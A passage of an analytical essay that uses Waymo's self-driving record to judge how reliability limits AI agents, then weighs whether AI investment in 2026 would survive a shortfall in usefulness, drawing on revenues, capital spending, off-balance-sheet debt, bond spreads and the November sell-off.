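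Better evidence will be expensive to collect. In May 2026, Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's graph has no data at 95% or 99% success. Sample size is one obstacle. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tasks without a single failure. For less than once in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. Even if an agent had succeeded in all 130 of its attempts at the Princeton group's airline tasks, its true failure rate could still have been above 2%.

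## What happened with self-driving cars

Driving is one of the few jobs that AI systems have done often enough for anyone to measure several nines of reliability. Sceptics and optimists about language models both cite it as a precedent. Sceptics say driverless cars looked almost finished in 2014 and still can't drive everywhere a person can. Optimists reply that people in 15 American cities can now call a taxi with nobody at the wheel.

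### Demonstrations, promises and closures

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Around 2014, a friend who worked there took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. He told Patel he had thought the technology was very close. Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix.

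Companies planned to grow much faster than they did. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar and up to 62,000 minivans from Chrysler, but in August 2025 its commercial fleet had about 2,000 vehicles. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it was 2025 when Tesla began a small service in Austin.

Many competitors gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, which later turned to trucks. Lyft sold its unit to Toyota, Apple closed its car project, and startups such as Argo and Drive.ai disappeared. The biggest failure was Cruise, a General Motors company once valued at $30 billion. Cruise had 400 vehicles in San Francisco in 2023, but General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo was running driverless cars on the same streets, so these closures are better evidence that few companies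 would pay to finish the work than that it was impossible.

### Waymo's service in late 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and now gives more than 500,000, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). It took 11 years to launch in its first city, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that when the company announced in early 2026 that it had reached 500,000 weekly rides, it was in ten cities and had added seven of them within a year. This supports Patel's suggestion that a system with the basic skills can move to a new place fairly quickly.

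Growth has been slower since then. In California, where Waymo must report its rides to a regulator, it gave a record of about 357,000 rides a week in September, only 8% more than at its previous peak in April. Waymo is also still tiny next to ordinary ride-hailing. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, while Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips worldwide.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

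| Type of crash | People, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 |

If each mile counts as one step, human drivers avoid injury crashes with about 5.4 nines of reliability, and Waymo with about 6.2. This helps explain why early demonstrations misled so many people. A car with three nines per mile would complete a twenty-mile test drive without a crash 98% of the time and impress nearly everyone who rode in it. But it would crash about once every 1,000 miles, which many people drive in a month.

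Waymo's comparison has some weaknesses. The human figures leave out freeways. The last row of the table is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that people would have had over the same distance. Waymo also raised the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That seems reasonable, since Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but without the adjustment, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

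Other studies also find a large advantage. Waymo reports that its own researchers, in an analysis of the first 56.7 million miles for the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than with human drivers. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The gap was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

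### Help from people

Remote workers still help driverless cars. When a car can't determine what to do, such as which lane to take, it can stop and send a question to a worker, who picks an answer or sometimes draws a path for it. Karpathy complains that the companies have moved the person out of sight instead of removing them.

From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The rate was the same in the previous quarter.

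That is one stop every 204 miles. The car therefore has a little over two nines of reliability per mile at driving without help, compared with more than six at avoiding injuries. Most of these stops were probably unrelated to an imminent crash. Waymo evidently needed a car that usually recognised when it was stuck and could wait safely for an answer, rather than one that could handle every mile by itself.

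This is encouraging for anyone building a useful product from an imperfect system, but it depends on the helper being right. In January 2026 a car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*.

### What still goes wrong

Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. The company estimates that a person drives a little under a million miles in a lifetime, so an event that a typical driver encounters once in a lifetime should happen to Waymo's cars about four times a week.

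Some of its persistent problems aren't that rare. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had passed school buses while their red lights were flashing. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

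Waymo has done worse on freeways. It stopped using them in May 2026, after its cars had driven into construction zones, and began to return at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered another construction zone in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next day one of its cars tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zones.

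So expanding to a new city has lately been easier for Waymo than expanding to a new kind of road in a city where it already operated. Freeway driving is also worth a lot of money. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon, said that trips to airports are a "huge fraction" of the value Waymo could gain, and many of them need a freeway (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

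Copies of the same software also tend to fail together. When a blackout in San Francisco turned off traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at intersections across the city, and workers had to retrieve at least 63 of them manually. Some human drivers would also have been confused, but not all in the same way at once.

### Tesla's position

Tesla sells cars to the public with software that does much of the driving while the owner supervises, and it hopes to turn that software into a driverless system that works almost anywhere. Waymo, by contrast, began with more sensors, detailed maps and a limited area. Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving program, still thinks Tesla's approach will scale better.

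Tesla has achieved much less so far. When Waymo reached ten cities, Tesla had its service in Austin but lacked the permits to run driverless cars in California. Tesla's crash rate also can't be compared with Waymo's, because companies don't have to tell the federal regulator how many miles their cars drive without a person in control. The Insurance Institute found that only Waymo volunteered the figure.

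### Two bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen more such bets, because almost everyone he met disagreed with him. That April he thought he had a 60% chance of winning.

He lost because Phoenix was the only city that clearly counted when the deadline came. Looking back, he thought that 30% to 40% would have been a better estimate on the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He also disputed the common story that everyone had been wildly optimistic. The three people he consulted who worked on self-driving cars had told him even odds seemed crazy.

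Christiano then guessed that ten of the country's 50 largest cities would have such a service in about two and a half years, or around January 2026. Waymo was in ten cities by that spring, although one of them, Orlando, isn't among the 50 largest, and Dallas and Houston admitted only people from a waiting list until August. His second forecast was off by less than a year, compared with about three years for his first, perhaps because by 2023 he could extrapolate from a working service.

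In 2010, the journalist Timothy B. Lee made a longer bet about autonomous vehicles with his friend Ryan Avent, which Lee won when it came due in March 2026. But a bet with a fixed deadline can make a delay look like a failure. Christiano lost his bet in 2023, yet three years later self-driving cars were on the streets of Phoenix and Los Angeles.

### How far the comparison holds

Language models share one problem with self-driving cars, which is that a good demonstration covers mostly common situations. The school-bus recall is also a warning for companies that expect to patch an agent's faults one at a time, because a patch may work in every case the engineers tried and still fail in others.

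But driving is unusually unforgiving of slow decisions. At 30 miles an hour a car travels 13 metres every second, so it can't spend two minutes reasoning about a strange object ahead, or take a vote among several copies of its software. Longer reasoning and voting are among the main ways that language models have become more dependable.

The computer also has to fit in the car and run on its battery. Suppose an electric car has a 55 kilowatt-hour battery that lasts for ten hours of driving. A 36-watt computer would use about 0.7% of the battery in that time. One that used 100 times as much power would cut the driving time to about six hours. By contrast, a company that wants to run a language model 100 times larger can put it in a data centre, if it can afford to.

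Self-driving cars differ from language models most in how much a half-finished product is worth. In the earlier formula for labour saved, p − c, the labour spent checking (c) is close to 1 for a self-driving car, because its supervisor has to watch the road for the whole trip, so almost no labour is saved. (Drivers do pay for such systems, presumably for comfort.) The Insurance Institute adds that supervising is monotonous and that people's attention drifts. With a language model, a bad draft of a letter does no harm unless someone sends it, and someone who asks for a computer program can run the tests in a few minutes, discard the program if it fails, and try again.

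Christiano made a similar point in 2023. Most minutes of driving are easy, and the skill lies in avoiding mistakes in the rare moments that are hard. He thought most jobs weren't like that, and that it was "pretty ungrounded" to expect reliability to hold back software engineering as much as it had held back cars. Programming agents have since improved much faster than self-driving cars did, as he would have predicted.

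In some ways, though, driving is easier to automate than the work given to agents. It is a single job with a clear measure of failure, and a car can usually stop when it is in doubt. An agent halfway through reorganising a company's accounts may have no equally safe place to stop. A remote worker can often help a car after checking its cameras, but a person asked to help an agent at step 200 may have to read the previous 199 steps. Agents also have to detect when they need help, and in the Princeton tests newer agents weren't clearly better at detecting their own failures on general-assistant tasks.

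Self-driving cars are therefore a good guide to agents that act alone and can't undo their mistakes, such as those that make payments or control machinery. These agents may well take a decade. The comparison doesn't fit coding, research and writing well, because people already get value there from systems far less reliable than any car on the road.

### The money during the wait

Investors kept funding driverless cars while the technology was late. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, fifteen years after Google began the project. In February 2026 it raised another $16 billion, at a valuation of $126 billion. Five years earlier, analysts had valued it at about $30 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Waymo also borrowed $5 billion in October.

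Waymo is still expensive to run. The division of Alphabet (Google's parent company) that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

This is evidence against the idea that slow progress in reliability must bring a winter, but one company's funding doesn't show what happened to investment in the whole field. Waymo also had an exceptional owner in Alphabet, which could pay for years of losses out of its profits from search and advertising. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) repeats an earlier report that Alphabet would supply $13 billion of the February funding, leaving about $3 billion from other investors. General Motors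 could probably have afforded to keep funding Cruise too, but it chose to stop.

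## Whether investment would survive a shortfall in usefulness

Alphabet could wait for Waymo because search advertising paid for the delay. Spending on language models is now too large for most of the big cloud companies to fund this way. They spend more than their operations bring in, mainly because of AI, and borrow the difference. Continued investment therefore depends heavily on how soon customers pay enough to cover that difference.

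### Better models, slow customers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who described the gap between capability and reliability, take a position between an AI winter and rapid transformation. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between improving models, turning them into products, and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades. They cite electricity as a precedent. Factories gained little from it until their owners had redesigned buildings and working practices around it, which took nearly 40 years from the first central power station. Risky uses spread even more slowly because a hospital, for example, needs evidence that a system is safe before relying on it.

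The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar view in Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* by asking which projects finish first. Chatbots already answer many everyday questions almost perfectly, so those answers can't improve much. Harder projects, such as new medicines, may advance quickly in the laboratory, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials and regulators. Cowen expects people to complain, mostly wrongly, that AI has stalled.

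Cowen also counted mathematics olympiad problems among the hard projects. Models have since solved much harder problems, so a hard project can finish quickly when it doesn't need a clinical trial. But a proof about fluid flow changes almost nobody's daily life, which was also part of his point.

The share of American businesses using AI nearly doubled in a year, from 13% to 25% in October 2026, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*. If it kept rising by 12 percentage points a year, it would pass 80% within five years. In WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan says he doesn't know whether AI in business will spread like radio, which went from about 10% penetration in the United States to 90% within a decade, or like washing machines, which took several decades.

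A count of businesses that use AI is a poor measure of how much each one uses it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They also found only small effects on jobs and productivity. They did most of the analysis by June 2026.

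If adoption is slow, we should expect neither an AI winter nor a sudden transformation. Suppose AI eventually raises a country's output by 20%. If that takes 20 years, it adds about 0.9% a year, which is a lot for a rich economy but not an upheaval, whereas over three years it would add more than 6% a year. In both cases customers keep buying more, so funders have little reason to abandon the field.

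Investors who paid prices that assumed returns within three years could lose most of their money if those returns take 20 years, even if AI succeeds completely. At an interest rate of 10%, $100 is worth $75 today if it arrives in three years, but $15 if it arrives in 20.

### The financial case for a winter

Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argues that language models are a bad business even when they work. The companies use similar methods and data, so none can keep a lead, and they compete on price. Training is also getting more expensive. The Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop, and answering customers' questions adds to that cost. Marcus also blames unreliability for the low returns that companies got from AI in a series of studies. He allows that the models may be improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions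 invested.

AI companies are competing on price. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them again, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI said the cuts had increased usage. But a company that halves its price has to double its sales to keep the same revenue, and it also has to pay for the extra computing.

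In *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026), Ed Zitron, a technology writer and fierce critic of the industry, is more concerned with cost. He starts from 190 gigawatts of planned data centres and an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that each gigawatt costs $80–100 billion. He puts the total at $9.5–15 trillion, although multiplying those figures gives $15.2–19 trillion. From figures like these he concludes that AI needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030.

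His total assumes that companies will build everything they have planned, which is doubtful because they can cancel projects they have only announced. But more cautious estimates are also enormous. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) puts the possible cost at 3.6% of American GDP every year through 2032, a total of about $10 trillion. The Week cites estimates that AI firms would need $3.5 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to justify the spending, and says they are unlikely to get it.

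A technical plateau would make all this worse. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told The Guardian that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", and that the result could be a financial crash because many investors expect progress to continue at its current pace. But he considers a stall unlikely, as Landymore also reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. Bengio's warning is about the damage a stall would do, and people who quote it without mentioning that he thinks one unlikely make it sound like a forecast.

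In November 2026 the AI100 panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel, Constantin reports, found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, although Nvidia alone had provided more than 15% of the American stock market's gains in 2025. This lack of visible impact is the best-supported part of the financial case for a stall. But Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect it early in a slow success, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

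### What customers are paying

By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. (Annualised revenue is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year.) Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. In October OpenAI told investors that its own annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of December, according to one person who spoke to Reuters.

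OpenAI had also just cut its revenue forecast by $20 billion. Marcus (2026) lists this among several bad signs in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* A company can grow very fast and still miss its forecast, and the miss matters if it signed contracts based on that forecast.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion, but this measure leaves out some costs, so it is weak evidence that the business can support itself. The Week notes that Anthropic lost $80 billion by another accounting measure, and *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a loss of $42 billion for 2025. Marcus dismisses the company's one profitable quarter as the product of subsidies from Elon Musk and of "tokenmaxxing", a fashion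 for using as many tokens as possible.

Anthropic's commitments have grown along with its sales. Zitron counted $375 billion of them in June, and by November they had reached nearly $900 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That equals about 28 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. Anthropic is betting that its revenue will soon be much higher.

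Investment might survive a shortfall in usefulness. Revenue would have to grow by about 81% a year to rise from $100 billion in mid-2026 to $3.5 trillion six years later. Anthropic has been growing much faster than that, and other firms also sell AI, so OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't have to earn all of it. But growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and $3.5 trillion is about 9% of American GDP.

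Demand looks solid for now. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Most of them can't bring in much revenue each, and Anthropic's prospectus suggests that it earns more from businesses than from individual subscribers. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has been especially important to its growth. An agent that works all day uses far more computing than a person who asks a few questions, so revenue can rise quickly even if the number of customers doesn't. In Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), the analyst Nicholas Mersch argues that this boom differs from the dot-com era because customers are using the capacity companies build.

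### How much of the economy rests on AI

If the whole American economy depended on AI spending, an end to that spending could cause a deep recession, which would make it harder for AI funding to recover. Some economists calculated that AI spending accounted for 92% of American growth in 2025. Others said 39%, and several large banks later put its direct contribution close to zero, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

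The disagreement is mostly about imports. GDP counts what a country produces, so economists subtract imports. Computer equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it is made in Asia. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and imports all the computer equipment, the project adds about $2.5 billion to American GDP.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, allows for this in a simulation that uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Together, the building and the stock market boom that came with it have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the calculation.

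In the model, if the construction and the stock gains both disappeared, GDP would fall by about as much as it had risen, but faster. A 0.6% loss would hurt, but it would be well short of a depression. Furman warns that this is just one model, and a panic among lenders could do damage that a simulation of spending and share prices would not capture.

### What a fall of half would mean

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, most of it related to AI. Fortune reports that for 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025.

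If the four then cut their spending by half, they would spend $370 billion, about 10% less than in 2025. A fall of that size worldwide would meet Grunewald's test for a winter. But 2025 was a record year for AI spending, and few people thought the field was short of money then. Researchers would also have more computing power than in 2025, because the data centres finished since then would still be running.

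The technology analyst Benedict Evans has defended the spending by comparing it with the oil and gas industry's, which is about $600 billion a year. "It's not an impossible amount of money," he told The Guardian. Four companies have since planned to spend more than that. His argument that they can afford it was much stronger when they were paying for it from their profits.

### How a mild disappointment becomes a sharp cut

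Construction depends on how fast demand grows, so it can collapse while demand is still rising. Suppose a cloud company has 100 units of computing, all in use, and expects demand to grow by 60%. It builds 60 more units. Demand grows by only 30%, so the company has 160 units and customers for 130. If demand grows by another 30% the next year, to 169, the company needs just nine new units. It has cut construction by 85%, although its customers use 69% more than at the start.

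Debt makes the cut larger. The Week reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta borrowed about $214 billion in 2026, up from $83 billion in 2025. For example, a company that earns $150 billion in cash, owes $50 billion in rent and interest, and spends $120 billion on new data centres would have to borrow $20 billion. If its earnings came in 10% lower and lenders refused to lend more, it would have $85 billion left for construction after rent and interest, a cut of 29%. If lenders still provided the $20 billion, the cut would be 12.5%.

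Much of what the companies owe doesn't yet appear as debt. A cloud company often signs a long lease on a data centre that someone else will build, and the builder borrows against the promised rent. American accounting rules keep the lease off the cloud company's balance sheet until the building is in use. In the joint venture for Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80%, which kept the full debt off Meta's books (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

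The European Central Bank (ECB) counts more than $4 trillion of such commitments at eight companies. The Federal Reserve, using a different list and method, counts more than $3 trillion at seven. These contracts would at first keep money flowing in a downturn, because the companies have to pay for the capacity whether or not they need it. Any savings would therefore have to come from new projects. The ECB adds that if earnings disappointed, the hidden debt would gradually move onto balance sheets and the companies' credit ratings would fall, making borrowing more expensive when they need it.

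Suppliers also fund some of the demand themselves. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a customer that spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside money has come in. If it stops investing, the sales stop too. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that arrangements like this make real demand hard to measure. The ECB also thinks today's share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

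### The sell-off of November 2026

Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November over a personal scandal that involved an alleged Chinese spy. Traders worried about AI funding as well as the loss of a successful executive, because Nvidia lends to its customers and invests in them. They call the company the "Bank of AI", and a trader quoted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's exit jolts tech world, raises AI concerns* (Banerjee, 2026) asked whether smaller companies would lose their funding.

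Four days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?* that the bubble seemed to have popped. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 10% that week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, even though Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) blames doubts about how companies finance AI, along with high interest rates and the trouble at Nvidia.

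But in the same week Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in the largest stock market debut in history, and its shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and in that week the broader S&P 500 rose by the most since April 2025. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest companies, slipped back into a bear market (at least 20% below its peak) before it recovered some ground. Marcus has admitted that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, and this time he announced their end three days before Anthropic's record share sale.

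Anthropic's success in raising money is less reassuring than it looks. About a quarter of the money, $26 billion, came from private sales of shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell chips or computing and so profit when Anthropic buys more of either. An investor can also believe in the models and still think that the industry is building too much: Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital asked for $5 billion of the shares, said it had reduced its holdings in companies that make chips and build data centres.

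Bond prices give a clearer idea of who would survive a shortfall. A bond's spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a very safe one. Head Topics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects* gives the median increases over the three months to early December:

| Borrower | Increase in spread, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
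| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave | 5.57 |

On $10 billion of new debt, the increase in interest rates adds about $15 million a year to the four largest companies' costs. It adds $557 million for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5%, and the company says it won't sell more at such prices, but it can still borrow at 7–7.5% against Nvidia chips. So lenders are still willing to fund AI, but they want collateral from weak borrowers and charge strong ones slightly more than before.

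A moderate shortfall in usefulness would therefore probably bankrupt some of the specialist data-centre companies and shrink the boom without ending it. Similarly, many of the companies that built networks during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s failed, Croucher notes, but demand eventually caught up and the networks were used. The parallel is weaker for AI chips, which go out of date much sooner than buried cable. The ECB lists loans that outlast the assets they financed as one of the similarities to 2008.

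An AI winter would take something worse, such as several years without revenue growth. The four largest companies would then have good reason to stop building, even if they could borrow cheaply. Competition might keep them spending for a while. The venture capitalist Lu Zhang told Investing News Network that these companies can't risk letting a rival control access to computing, so they have to invest "regardless (of whether) they like it or not".

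### Slowdowns by choice or by law

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the company's security and make the model safer. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei doesn't want a general halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in the L.A. Times article *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026).

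Governments and voters could impose longer delays. Constantin reports that Americans voted against AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November elections. Democratic gains in Congress and the states have also made it more likely that new laws will slow construction. Strict limits could halve investment even if researchers kept finding better methods and customers still wanted more computing than anyone could supply.

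From outside, a chosen delay can look like a technical limit, because both leave a long gap between new models. At a technical limit, a larger training run brings little improvement, and investors are right to stop paying for one. After a chosen delay, the company can still start the run and get the improvement late. But late revenue is a problem for anyone with rent due, whatever caused the delay. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September and other industry leaders agreed, AI and chip shares fell around the world, though chip shares recovered within about a week.

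Anthropic's next model will arrive at least six weeks later than planned. Anyone looking for a plateau in 2027 will have to allow for that delay, which will not be evidence that scaling has stopped working.
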